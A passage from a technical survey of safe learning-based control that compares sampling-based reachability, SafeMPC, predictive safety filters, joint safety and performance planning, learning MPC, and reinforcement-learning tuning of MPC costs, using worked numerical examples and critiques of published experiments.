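In a simulated pendulum task with a 31-step horizon, Prajapat and colleagues compared the predicted sets with a reference made from 200,000 sampled functions. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially and were far too large. A common approximation, which linearises the model and treats errors at successive steps as independent, gave sets that were much too small, which is dangerous. Sets made from just 20 sampled functions came close to the reference. But the range covered by 20 samples always lies inside the full range of possible trajectories, so it can miss the true one.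 The 2024 paper proves that this gap closes only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

The 2025 reachability paper calculates how many samples are enough. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that one sampled function lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the true error $g$ at every input. The chance that all $M$ samples miss is at most $(1-p)^M$, so at least one is close enough with the required probability if

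$$M \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The other half of $\delta$ covers the chance that $p$ is wrong, since its calculation relies on the GP's error bounds and a known RKHS norm bound $B$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the formula requires 51 samples if $p = 0.1$ and about 53,000 if $p = 0.0001$. Reducing $\epsilon$ makes $p$ fall very quickly, and for Matérn kernels the required number of samples grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

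The planner then surrounds each sampled trajectory with a ball that allows for the tolerance and noise. The balls still grow step by step, but they start from a much smaller error. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks the half-width after seven steps from 1.29 to about 0.013.

To ensure recursive feasibility, the controller must also discard, after each action, every sampled function whose new predictions differ from its old ones by more than a calculated amount. Otherwise, a function that was wrong about the last step could predict a constraint violation from the new state and invalidate the shifted plan. A sample within $\epsilon$ of the truth never differs by that much, so the controller always keeps it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a valid plan then exists at every step and the system never breaks its constraints. If the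 terminal cost also meets the decrease condition for every sample, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the goal that shrinks as $\epsilon$ and the noise decrease. This restores, up to a tolerance, the Lyapunov property that SafeMPC lacks.

In simulation, Prajapat and colleagues predicted a car's path through a 51-step lane change. With enough samples (they used up to 20 million), the predicted set stayed on the track, while SafeMPC's ellipsoids became extremely large within 14 steps. The action sequence was fixed and came from the true dynamics, so this tested prediction rather than control. In a separate closed-loop test, the controller brought a pendulum upright without breaking a constraint. Seventy samples were enough for a 99.9% safety level, which depends on a probability they estimated by simulation. This task was easier than balancing with a weak motor because the controller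 could accelerate the pendulum about five times as strongly as gravity.

The two sampling papers used the same type of processor and graphics card. The table compares the computing time per control step with the time available. An iteration is one round of improving the plan.

| Simulated system | Time available | Samples | Iterations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (2024) | 60 ms | 20 | 1 | 32 ms |
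| Car (2024) | 60 ms | 20 | 2 | 64 ms |
| Car (2024) | 60 ms | 80 | 1 | 111 ms |
| Pendulum (2025) | 15 ms | 70 | 1 | 105 ms |

The car demonstration used 20 samples and two iterations, which took slightly longer than the time available. The pendulum controller, which has the finite-sample guarantee, would have to be seven times faster to run in real time. Slow planning is workable in simulation because the simulation can be paused, but a real pendulum would keep falling while the controller computed its next action.

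### Plans that allow for learning

Both sampling papers train the GP only before the run. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues keep adding data while the system runs. Every plan must lead back to the safe set under all functions that satisfy the current and all earlier error bounds. New data can only rule out some of these functions, so a valid plan stays valid when the model changes. The system doesn't have to actually return to the safe set, because the controller can adopt a new plan before it gets there.

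Even a planner of this kind assumes that its current uncertainty will last until the end of the plan, although the machine will take a measurement at every step. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) includes this future learning in the plan. It assumes that the dynamics have a known form with a few unknown parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and that disturbances are bounded. Each step then provides a noisy measurement of the parameters. How much the measurement narrows their range depends on the planned motion and the disturbance bound, but not on the measured value, so the planner can calculate in advance how much uncertainty will remain in the worst case.

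Suppose a constant push on the system is known only to within ±0.1 and disturbances are at most ±0.02. The update rule guarantees that one measurement will reduce the uncertainty about the push to about ±0.023. The rest of the plan can use this smaller range, so the tube is narrower than one based on ±0.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues report real-time performance with a solver that runs on a graphics card. They applied the method to a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and eight unknown joint-damping parameters, whereas the GP examples above have two to four state variables. In a hardware test, they used it to learn how a small Crazyflie drone's thrust translates into acceleration while the drone stabilised itself. The method can handle systems of this size partly because it learns only a few parameters. If the assumed form of the dynamics leaves out an effect, the disturbance bound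 has to be large enough to cover it, and learning does not reduce that part of the tube.

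## Adding the task with safety filters or joint planning

SafeMPC's proof of safety holds whatever the planner minimises, so the engineer can choose the objective to suit the task. The planner could minimise the predicted cost of the safe plan, but that plan is often too short to judge an action by. Koller and colleagues describe a race car approaching a bend. The planner needs to predict only a moment ahead to check that the car can still brake, but much further to determine how steering now affects the speed after the bend. Lengthening the safe plan doesn't help much, because its predicted sets grow until no plan is valid.

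Engineers therefore separate safety from the task. A *safety filter* leaves the task to a learner and uses MPC only to check the learner's proposed actions. In *joint planning*, one controller makes a short plan for safety and a longer one for the task.

### How a predictive safety filter works

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed the predictive safety filter. At every step the learner proposes an action $u_L$, and the filter solves

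$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L - v_0\|$$

subject to

$$\mu_0 = x,\quad \mu_{i+1} = \hat f(\mu_i, v_i),\quad \mu_i \in (1-\varepsilon_i)\,\mathcal{X},\quad v_i \in (1-\varepsilon_i)\,\mathcal{U},\quad \mu_N \in (1-\varepsilon_N)\,\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the learned model's best estimate of the dynamics, and the margins $\varepsilon_i$ allow for its errors. Another constraint keeps the model's error bound below a tolerance along the whole plan, so the plan avoids regions where the model is too uncertain.

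If a valid plan can begin with $u_L$, the machine carries out $u_L$. Otherwise it carries out $v_0$, the nearest action that can begin a valid plan. If the solver finds no plan of $N$ steps, the filter falls back on its last full plan, as SafeMPC does. Unlike SafeMPC, it corrects the remaining steps by solving the problem again over the shorter horizon.

The margins do the job of SafeMPC's ellipsoids. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some feedback could pull the real trajectory towards the planned one, shrinking a measure of the distance between them by a factor $\sqrt\rho$ at each step. The margins then follow the rule

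$$\varepsilon_0 = 0, \qquad \varepsilon_{i+1} = \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon\,(\sqrt{\rho})^{\,i}.$$

The filter never computes this feedback, so the engineer only has to know that it exists. With the values from the paper's experiment, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limits shrink by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at the twentieth. In a plan of 58 steps, no allowed states would be left at the last step.

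Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every $\varepsilon$ there is an error tolerance small enough to make the filter safe. If the filter finds a valid plan at the start, the system then meets its constraints at all times with the chosen probability. This is the strong, joint kind of guarantee. But the theorem gives no value for the tolerance, so they suggest lowering it in simulation until no run breaks a constraint.

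The proof does not depend on any property of $u_L$, so the filter can be used with any learner. Together, the machine and the filter form a system that accepts every action and has no constraints of its own. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can control this system without modification, and so could a human learner, such as a student driver. The engineer can also keep the filter when the task changes. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) notes that the learner can pursue a reward that is only available as a measurement, whereas an MPC controller needs the cost as a formula.

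### First tests, on a pendulum and a car

Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a pendulum that has to swing up from hanging to upright without passing the upright position by more than 5 degrees. In the safe set, the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moves at no more than 30 degrees per second. The backup controller applies no torque. Each plan must therefore include a way back down to the safe set, which doesn't have to be near the goal.

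The learner used a simple random search over policies that always push with full torque in either direction. After eight episodes of 70 steps, about 30 seconds in all, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a constraint, whereas the same learner broke constraints without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved, though Wabersich and Zeilinger give no count. They set the error bound from the model's standard deviation and chose the margins by simulation, so the result doesn't test the theorem's probability guarantee.

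Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that a filter can also fail if its assumptions are slightly wrong. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

The 2019 version by Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues allows for unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise. No controller can rule out a violation under such noise, so they guarantee that each constraint holds with a set probability at each step. They plan with a linear model and a tube, as Aswani and colleagues do, but their tube contains the true state with at least that probability instead of with certainty.

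They tested this on a simulated car with six state variables that had to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The learner tuned a linear controller by Bayesian optimisation. They set the safety guarantee at 98% per step, which permits an average of 1.2 violating steps in a 60-step episode, but the filtered car stayed on the road in every episode. Without the filter, the car often left the road.

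The filter planned with large margins, limiting forward acceleration to 0.44 metres per second squared when the car was allowed 2, and using only 87% of the road's width. Even so, over 100 repetitions the filtered learner converged only slightly more slowly than the unfiltered one and ended with a slightly higher average cost. Wabersich and colleagues consider some loss of this kind inevitable when a filter restricts the available actions.

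### When the nearest safe action is a bad one

Koller and colleagues object that the filter and the learner work separately. A learner that ignores the constraints may keep choosing actions that would violate them while the filter keeps overriding those actions, which wastes effort and can make the machine oscillate. They also give an example in which the filter blocks the task completely.

The state is an integer $x$, and the actions $-1$, $0$ and $+1$ move it by that amount. The system starts at 0, and negative states are unsafe. State $-1$ has a cost of $-2$ (a reward of 2), state $1$ has a cost of $-1$, and all other states have zero cost. A planner that ignores the constraint proposes $-1$, and the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action, $0$. This repeats at every step, so the system stays at 0 forever. If it had moved to 1 and stayed there, its total cost with a discount factor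 of 0.9 would have been $-9$ instead of 0.

The filter selected a poor action because it measures distance between actions, and actions that are close together can have very different outcomes. A better model would not help, since the example has no model error.

The planner also contributes to the failure because it never learns from the results of its actions. A policy trained with the filter in place would learn that the actions $-1$ and $0$ have the same effect at 0 and that $+1$ earns a reward. The example is therefore a strong argument against adding a filter to a finished controller, but a weaker one against filters in general.

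### Training with the filter in the loop

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes and proves this reply. The theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe for ever. If a learner trains and runs behind such a filter, and its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the filtered system, then the executed policy is safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

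The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy gets the same return with or without it. Whatever the learner proposes, the filtered actions form a safe policy. The best return achievable with the filter is therefore the same as the best return of any safe policy without it. This doesn't contradict the loss that Wabersich and colleagues call inevitable, because they compare the filtered learner with an unsafe one.

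A predictive filter with a learned model blocks some safe actions, changes as data arrive, and can give an output that depends on how long ago it last found a full plan. Oh and colleagues assume none of this happens. For a fixed but overcautious filter, the same reasoning shows only that the learner can match the best policy among those the filter would leave unchanged. The remaining loss comes from the filter's conservatism, so training with the filter in the loop can't remove it. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes.

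Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car drives to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulates each action followed by a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can come to a stop. With this filter the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. A filter that needed less computation, because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two learners without a filter.

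On the goal task, the filtered learners matched the final return of soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a filter. On the circle task, the learner with the stricter filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return than SAC. Driving fast near a wall causes many crashes, and SAC's training episodes ended at each crash, so the filter probably prevented a lot of wasted experience. These results provide little evidence about filters with uncertain models, because the filter looked ahead in the simulator itself. Oh and colleagues had also trained its fallback policy before they started counting violations.

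### What training in the loop gains on a drone

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much the learner benefits from training with the filter. They changed ordinary training in three ways: the filter corrects every action, the learner receives a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, and each episode starts from a state where the filter can find a plan.

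The penalty on corrections matters for learners that follow gradients. If the integer example had continuous actions, every negative proposal would have the same effect, so the gradient there would be zero. The penalty makes a proposal of $-1$ worse than one of $-0.5$, so the learner moves back towards the safe actions. From there, random exploration can find the positive ones.

In the first test, a simulated drone with 12 state variables flew a figure-eight. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure, so no safe policy could reach the perfect score of 250. The table gives average returns in tests with and without the filter. The last column measures how sharply the motor commands changed, since sharp changes are a sign that the learner and filter are working against each other.

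| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |

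Adding the filter to a finished policy reduced its return by about 10%, from 222.1 to 200.2, which quantifies Koller's objection. Training with the filter in the loop recovered nearly two thirds of that loss (214.1), and a plain penalty for violations recovered almost half (210.3). The difference between the two is small compared with the standard deviations of about 14. The clearer benefit of training with the filter is that violations during training almost disappeared. The few that remained arose because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints so that the filter's solver could always find a solution. No policy broke a constraint in tests with the filter on.

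A policy trained this way can come to depend on the filter. With a small penalty for corrections, it was useless without the filter, scoring 11.2. With a penalty of 10, it scored as well without the filter as with it, but it still broke constraints in flight without it, so the filter has to stay on.

Training in the loop also needed less experience. With all three changes, the drone passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps matters most where they are slow or expensive to run, as on a real machine.

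Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie, five flights each, with the filter on. The policy trained without the filter or a penalty scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the one trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316.1, 20% more. But a policy trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, so on the real drone, too, most of the gain did not require training with the filter. That policy broke constraints in 14.3% of its simulated training steps, compared with 6.3% for the policy trained with the filter.

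The filter's guarantee was weaker on the real drone. The largest measured model error was 0.127, but because of outliers the filter was designed for errors of up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. An error above that bound could have invalidated a plan.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) studies a harder manoeuvre, drifting a car along a path. The learner chose how sharply the path should curve, and the filter adjusted that choice. Training with the filter converged faster and earned a higher average reward than training without it. At first, the filter changed the learner's choices heavily, but the car still strayed so far from the path that episodes ended early. A filter can keep a car within its physical limits, but it can't make up for a policy that hasn't yet learned the task. Later in training, the learner needed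 few corrections.

### Planning for safety and performance together

Koller and colleagues prefer to give the controller that checks safety the task's cost as well. Their controller makes two plans at every step. The *safety plan* has $T$ steps, uses SafeMPC's ellipsoids and must end in the safe set. The *performance plan* has $H$ steps, usually more than $T$, and predicts the likely course of events instead of the worst case. The controller optimises both together:

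$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \ell(X_t, u_t^{\text{perf}})\right] \quad \text{subject to a valid safety plan and } u_0^{\text{perf}} = u_0^{\text{safe}}.$$

The random states $X_t$ come from an approximate model that treats each prediction as Gaussian. The machine carries out only the first action, which both plans share, before planning again. The safety plan covers that action, so errors in the approximate model can't endanger the machine. Aswani and colleagues also used one model for safety and another for cost, but applied the same actions to both throughout. Here the plans can differ after the first action, so a long performance plan doesn't have to meet worst-case constraints at every step.

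The integer example shows a drawback of this freedom. Suppose the performance plan looks three states ahead, the discount factor is 0.9, and the safety constraint applies only to the shared action. Moving to 1 and staying there has a total cost of $-0.9 - 0.81 - 0.73 = -2.44$. Waiting one step and then moving to the unsafe state $-1$ appears to have a lower cost of $-1.62 - 1.46 = -3.08$. The planner therefore waits, replans, and waits again, as with the filter. Koller and colleagues allow the plans to share more than one action, and two are enough to solve this example. The best plan then starts by moving to 1, regardless of what it includes later.

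Joint planning also gives up some of the filter's flexibility, because it can't serve an arbitrary learner or a reward without a formula.

### The cart-pole test

Koller and colleagues tested joint planning on a simulated cart that balances a pole while driving along a rail. The cart starts at $-2$ and should reach $2.6$, but the rail ends at $3.0$, so it has little room to overshoot. The pole must not fall to horizontal. Each experiment had 8 episodes of 50 steps, and they updated the model after each episode. They ran every experiment 6 times, for a total of 48 episodes per setting.

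SafeMPC used a two-step safety plan. The comparison controller had only the performance plan, with *chance constraints*, which limit the estimated probability of a violation at each planned step. It had no terminal constraint or backup controller. The costs in the table are from the last episode, averaged over the runs that didn't fail.

| Steps in performance plan | SafeMPC: failures | SafeMPC: cost | Chance constraints: failures | Chance constraints: cost |
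|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | over 1,000 | 87.5% | 281.88 |
| 10 | 0% | 661.04 | 10.4% | 164.26 |
| 15 | 0% | 163.42 | 18.7% | 153.16 |

The cost is the squared distance to the goal, summed over the episode. Koller and colleagues state an extra factor of 0.1, but with it a cart that never moved would have a total cost of only 108, less than any entry in the table. Without that factor, the total would be about 1,080, so SafeMPC's cost at a horizon of 5 is on the same scale as not moving.

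At a horizon of 15, safety reduced performance only slightly. SafeMPC's average cost was 6.7% higher than that of the chance-constrained controller, which failed in 9 of its 48 episodes. The true difference may be smaller, because the average leaves out the runs in which the chance-constrained controller failed. It is also uncertain, because each average covers at most six runs.

Performance worsened steeply with shorter performance plans. At a horizon of 10, SafeMPC's cost was four times that of the other controller, although both planned equally far ahead. Ten steps were evidently enough for the task itself, but not for the task combined with a guaranteed return to safety. This may be because the planner's objective hardly changes when the cart is far from the goal. A cart that has to accelerate cautiously may not get close enough within ten steps for moving to reduce the objective noticeably.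 When Koller and colleagues removed the performance plan and minimised the cost of the safety plan instead, the controller found no reasonable strategy.

With a five-step horizon, the chance-constrained controller failed because it didn't account for the later consequences of its actions. With fifteen steps, its failure rate rose from 10.4% to 18.7%, even though its cost fell. Koller and colleagues suggest this happened because the solver often found no valid plan and the controller had no backup plan.

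SafeMPC had no failures in 48 episodes per setting, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. As in their pendulum test, Koller and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 and computed the backup controller from the true dynamics. They did not run the filter they criticise on the same task, so the experiment shows the value of a long performance plan but not how much joint planning improves on a learner trained behind a filter.

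## Improving the MPC controller from experience

MPC loses performance when its plans are too short or its model is wrong. In the one-dimensional system from earlier sections, the next state is $1.2x + u$, a step costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the lowest possible total cost from $x = 1$ is 1.95. Suppose MPC has a correct model of this system but no terminal cost. If it plans one step ahead, it always chooses $u = 0$, because any other action raises the current cost and can only reduce costs after the plan ends. The state then grows without limit. Two-step plans give a total cost of 2.13, and three-step plans give 1.96.

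A longer horizon does not make up for a wrong model. A model that predicts $0.9x + u$ underestimates how fast a deviation grows. With this model, MPC applies about $-0.54x$ even with an unlimited horizon, and its total cost is 2.30, 18% above the minimum.

Data from earlier runs can reduce both losses. The controller can reuse the runs, adjust its cost function to compensate for errors in the model, or learn an estimate of the cost beyond the horizon.

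### Plans that end on a recorded run

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) considers a machine that repeats the same task from the same starting state. Its method, learning MPC, improves from run to run without a reference trajectory. Iterative learning control, an older technique, also improves from run to run, but the engineer has to supply a reference trajectory for the machine to follow. This suits a race car poorly, because finding the fastest line is the hard part of the problem.

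After every run that reaches the goal, the controller stores each state it visited and the cost of the rest of the run from that state. Each new plan must end exactly on a stored state, and the terminal cost $V_f$ is the lowest remaining cost on record for that state. The stored states therefore serve as the safe set, and the recorded actions serve as the backup controller. The engineer has to provide the first successful run, but this run can be very slow. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest a low-speed lap with a simple path-following controller.

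If the model is exact and there are no disturbances, the cost can't rise from one run to the next. Let $J_j$ be the total cost of run $j$ and $V_j$ the cost of the first plan made in that run. Then

$$J_j \le V_j \le J_{j-1}.$$

The second inequality holds because the first $N$ steps of the previous run are a valid plan. They end at a stored state, and the recorded cost from that state is no higher than the previous run's cost from there onward. The best plan's cost is no higher than the cost of this plan.

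The first inequality is the earlier performance guarantee for MPC, that the total cost of a run never exceeds the cost of its first plan. Recorded costs automatically satisfy the guarantee's condition on the terminal cost, because the cost remaining after a step equals the cost remaining before it minus the cost of that step.

The theorem allows the cost to stay the same from run to run, and this can happen with one-step plans. Suppose the first run of the one-dimensional system uses $u = -0.7x$, which visits the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on at a total cost of 1.99. A one-step plan from 1 has to land on one of these stored states. Landing on 0.5 gives the lowest total cost, so the controller repeats the first run forever. A two-step plan can pass through any state on its way to a stored one. The best goes from 1 through 0.39 to 0.125, with a total cost of 1.96.

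Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method in two simulations with exact models. In the first, the controller planned four steps ahead for a linear system with two state variables and limits on states and actions. In the second, a simplified car had to drive round an obstacle and stop at a target as soon as possible.

| Run | Linear system: cost | Car: steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied first run | 57.196 | 39 |
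| 1 | 49.931 | 21 |
| 2 | 49.917 | 18 |
| 3 | 49.916 | 17 |
| 4 | 49.916 | 16 |
| 5 | 49.916 | 16 |

The linear system's final cost matches the exact optimum, and a single run removed 99.8% of the excess cost over that optimum. The car's final route accelerates for the first half and brakes for the second, as expected for a fastest route. A separate solver, started from this route, found no faster one nearby. Since the controllers were given the dynamics from the start, all of the improvement came from overcoming the short horizon.

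Rosolia and Borrelli prove that, for convex problems, if the runs converge to a fixed trajectory, that trajectory is optimal under technical conditions, including a horizon of more than one step. An obstacle makes the problem non-convex, so only local optimality can be expected. Every plan has to rejoin a recorded run within $N$ steps, so a car that first passed the obstacle on the left may never switch to the right, even if that route is shorter.

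Choosing among individual stored states also makes the planning problem harder, because the solver has to combine discrete choices with continuous ones. *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller* (2020) describes a simpler version for linear systems. Plans may end anywhere in the convex hull of the stored states, the smallest convex set containing them, and the terminal cost interpolates between the recorded costs. This works because a weighted average of two runs of a linear system is also a possible run. It would not work for the car, since the average of a route to the left of the obstacle and a route to the right may go through the obstacle.

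### Runs that cannot be repeated exactly

With disturbances, repeating the recorded actions no longer leads to the recorded states. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) therefore replaces each recorded run with the set of states the controller could have reached under any disturbance within a known bound. It also replaces the recorded remaining cost with the worst-case remaining cost.

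This version of the controller provably always keeps the system within its constraints and brings it to a neighbourhood of the goal. If two successive runs start from the same state, the worst-case cost of the second is no higher than that of the first, though the actual cost can still rise if the disturbances are less favourable. The method starts from a small region around the goal in which a known linear controller works, rather than from a successful first run, and later runs can start farther away.

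The planner has to consider every sequence of extreme disturbances. If there are four extremes at each step, a three-step plan involves 64 sequences and a ten-step plan more than a million. A good terminal cost helps by allowing short plans. The reachable sets and worst-case costs are also hard to compute, so Rosolia and Borrelli approximate them by simulating the controller with randomly drawn disturbances, though these simulations can miss the worst case.

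*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) combines this approach with a model that adapts to data. The method also uses worst-case costs, but it adds the controller's predicted states to the terminal set, so the set can grow during a run instead of only between runs.

SAVED, the planner that Zhang modified with a Lyapunov network, is much more loosely related to learning MPC. Each plan must end in a state from which a model fitted to earlier runs predicts a high probability of completing the task. Zhang claims that the modified version keeps learning MPC's guarantee of improvement, but the proof of that guarantee requires either exact dynamics or a disturbance bound that covers every model error, and a neural network model provides neither.

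### Changing the cost to correct for the model

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fitting a wrong model more closely to data doesn't always help. If the model has the wrong form, the parameters that predict best may not be the ones that control best, and refitting can even make the controller worse. Gros and Zanon prove that one can instead keep the wrong model and change the cost function.

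Let $V^\star(x)$ be the lowest discounted cost any policy can achieve from $x$ on the real system, and $Q^\star(x,u)$ the lowest achievable cost if the first action is $u$. Let $\hat f$ be the wrong model. Gros and Zanon replace the cost of each step with

$$\hat\ell(x,u) = Q^\star(x,u) - \gamma\,V^\star(\hat f(x,u))$$

and use $V^\star$ as the terminal cost. In a one-step plan, the terminal cost $\gamma V^\star(\hat f(x,u))$ cancels the second term. The planner is left minimising $Q^\star(x,u)$, so it picks the best action for the real system whatever the model predicts. For a plan of $N$ steps, most terms cancel in the same way and the planned cost becomes

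$$Q^\star(x_0,u_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big[Q^\star(x_k,u_k) - V^\star(x_k)\big].$$

Each bracket is the extra cost of choosing $u_k$ instead of the best action, so it is never negative and is zero for the best action. The optimal policy therefore minimises every term.

In the one-dimensional example, where the model predicts $0.9x + u$ instead of $1.2x + u$, the modified cost without discounting is $2.23x^2 + 1.17xu + u^2$. The middle term is negative when the action pushes against the deviation. It therefore lowers the cost of such actions, which compensates for the model's underestimate of how much they are needed. With this cost and the terminal cost $1.95x^2$, MPC applies $-0.79x$ at any horizon, and its total cost on the real system is the optimal 1.95.

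The theorem also covers the case where the real system has random dynamics and the planner ignores the randomness. Its main condition is that $V^\star$ stays finite, on average, along the trajectories the model predicts for the optimal policy. States that break a constraint have infinite cost, so the theorem does not apply from a state where the model wrongly predicts that the optimal policy will let the pendulum fall.

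A long horizon can also make MPC sensitive to small errors in the terminal cost. Gros and Zanon give an example in which the next state is $x + u$ and each step costs $x^2 + 2u^2$. The best policy is $u = -0.5x$, with a total cost of 2 from $x = 1$. Their model wrongly predicts a next state of $2x + u$, so under the best policy the predicted state grows by half at every step. With the exact terminal cost, $2x^2$, MPC still finds the best policy. But if the terminal cost is slightly too high, a controller with a long enough horizon applies about $u = -1.33x$, which has a total cost of 5.1 on the real system from the same starting state.

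Computing the modified cost requires the true dynamics, and an engineer who knew those could simply use them as the model. Gros and Zanon therefore treat the theorem as a reason to let reinforcement learning search for a suitable cost. They give the MPC problem adjustable parameters $\theta$ in its step cost, terminal cost, constraints and model. Let $V_\theta(x)$ be the cost of its best plan from $x$, and $Q_\theta(x,u)$ the cost of the best plan that begins with $u$. After each step from $x$ to $x'$, the learner computes

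$$\tau = \ell(x,u) + \gamma V_\theta(x') - Q_\theta(x,u)$$

and changes $\theta$ by a small multiple of $\tau\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x,u)$. If the step turned out more expensive than planned, $\tau$ is positive and the update raises the planned cost of that action. This is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an MPC problem where other programs have a neural network.

Gros and Zanon concede that in most non-trivial cases no choice of parameters reproduces the modified cost exactly, and that the updates may not find the best parameters available. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good cost function exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will end up near it.

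The larger test is a simulated industrial evaporator whose product must reach a concentration of at least 25%. The planner's model treated the feed and temperatures as constant, but they varied randomly in the simulation. Compared with a controller tuned for the constant case, the learned one kept the concentration higher, violated the 25% limit less often and lowered the cost by about 7%. When Gros and Zanon made the simulation match the model, learning barely changed the parameters, which suggests that the 7% came from compensating for the model's errors. When learning started from a crude cost function instead, it improved the controller but had not converged after 100,000 samples.

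### Keeping the constraints during tuning

A broken constraint has infinite cost, which Q-learning can't use. Gros and Zanon therefore keep the limits on actions fixed but soften those on states, adding a large penalty for each violation. In another of their simulations, random disturbances often pushed a state below its lower limit at first, and the learner used the resulting penalties to find a safer setting. Learning from violations is acceptable if they only make a product slightly too dilute, but not if they let a pendulum fall and break.

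Gros and Zanon say that safety-critical constraints call for robust MPC, and they leave combining it with learning to later work. They also suggest tuning a second copy of the controller on data from the first, and replacing the first only after formally verifying the second. Alternatively, a learner could adjust only SafeMPC's objective. This cannot invalidate the safety proof, because the error bounds, constraints and backup controller stay the same. But the learner may not reach the optimal policy, because the constraints still reflect the original uncertainty.

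*Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) fits Gaussian processes (GPs) after each run to predict from the controller's parameters $\theta$ whether it will meet its constraints. The next update may choose only parameters that the GPs predict to be safe with a set probability. The predictions are poor at first, when there are few runs to learn from, so the paper suggests supplying prior knowledge or starting from parameters known to be safe, to which the learner can return.

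The tuned parameters can also belong to the safety condition itself. One example is the limit that Zhou and colleagues put on how fast their safety margin may shrink. Such a margin $h$ is called a *control barrier function*, and the limit has the form

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $h$ is the distance to a wall and the robot starts one metre away, their setting of $\alpha = 0.7$ lets it come within 10 centimetres after two steps, while $\alpha = 0.1$ requires at least 22 steps. As long as the model is exact and a permitted action exists, $h$ stays positive for any $\alpha$ in this range, so the learner can adjust $\alpha$ for performance without giving up safety.

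The Delft master's thesis *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, 2025) tests this idea with the kind of Q-learning Gros and Zanon use. In one version, the planner can relax the decay rate, and learning tunes how it does so. In another, a neural network sets the rate according to the state. A third version, for moving obstacles, uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. Dzhumageldyev reports that all three improved performance and remained safe on a simulated point mass, though they differed in complexity and in how often the planner could find a valid plan. The thesis leaves uncertainty and disturbances to future work. For unknown dynamics, the condition would need error bounds like those Zhou and colleagues add.

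### A learned terminal cost

*Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to be a Lyapunov function and uses it as the terminal cost. Training starts from recorded runs of an existing MPC controller, called the demonstrator. Zhang's Lyapunov network uses this paper's training objective.

Zhang cites a lemma from this work that, for a given horizon, MPC is stable if the terminal cost has at least a certain weight. This weight depends on the horizon. In the one-dimensional example, with one-step plans and the exact model, the state converges only if the terminal cost exceeds $0.2x^2$, about a tenth of the true future cost. With two-step plans, the terminal cost can be zero.

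Giving the terminal cost too much weight also raises the total cost, but mainly at short horizons. If the terminal cost is ten times the true future cost, the controller pushes too hard to reach the goal quickly, and the total cost is 2.31 with one-step plans, 1.96 with two-step plans and 1.95 with three-step plans. A learned terminal cost therefore matters most when the computer has time only for short plans, which is also when errors in it raise the total cost most.

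With an imperfect model, the lemma guarantees only that the system ends up in an area around the goal. The size of this area depends on the model error, the horizon and the weight. Zhang multiplied the network's output by factors such as 0.001 because training was otherwise numerically unstable, but did not report whether the result still met the minimum weight.

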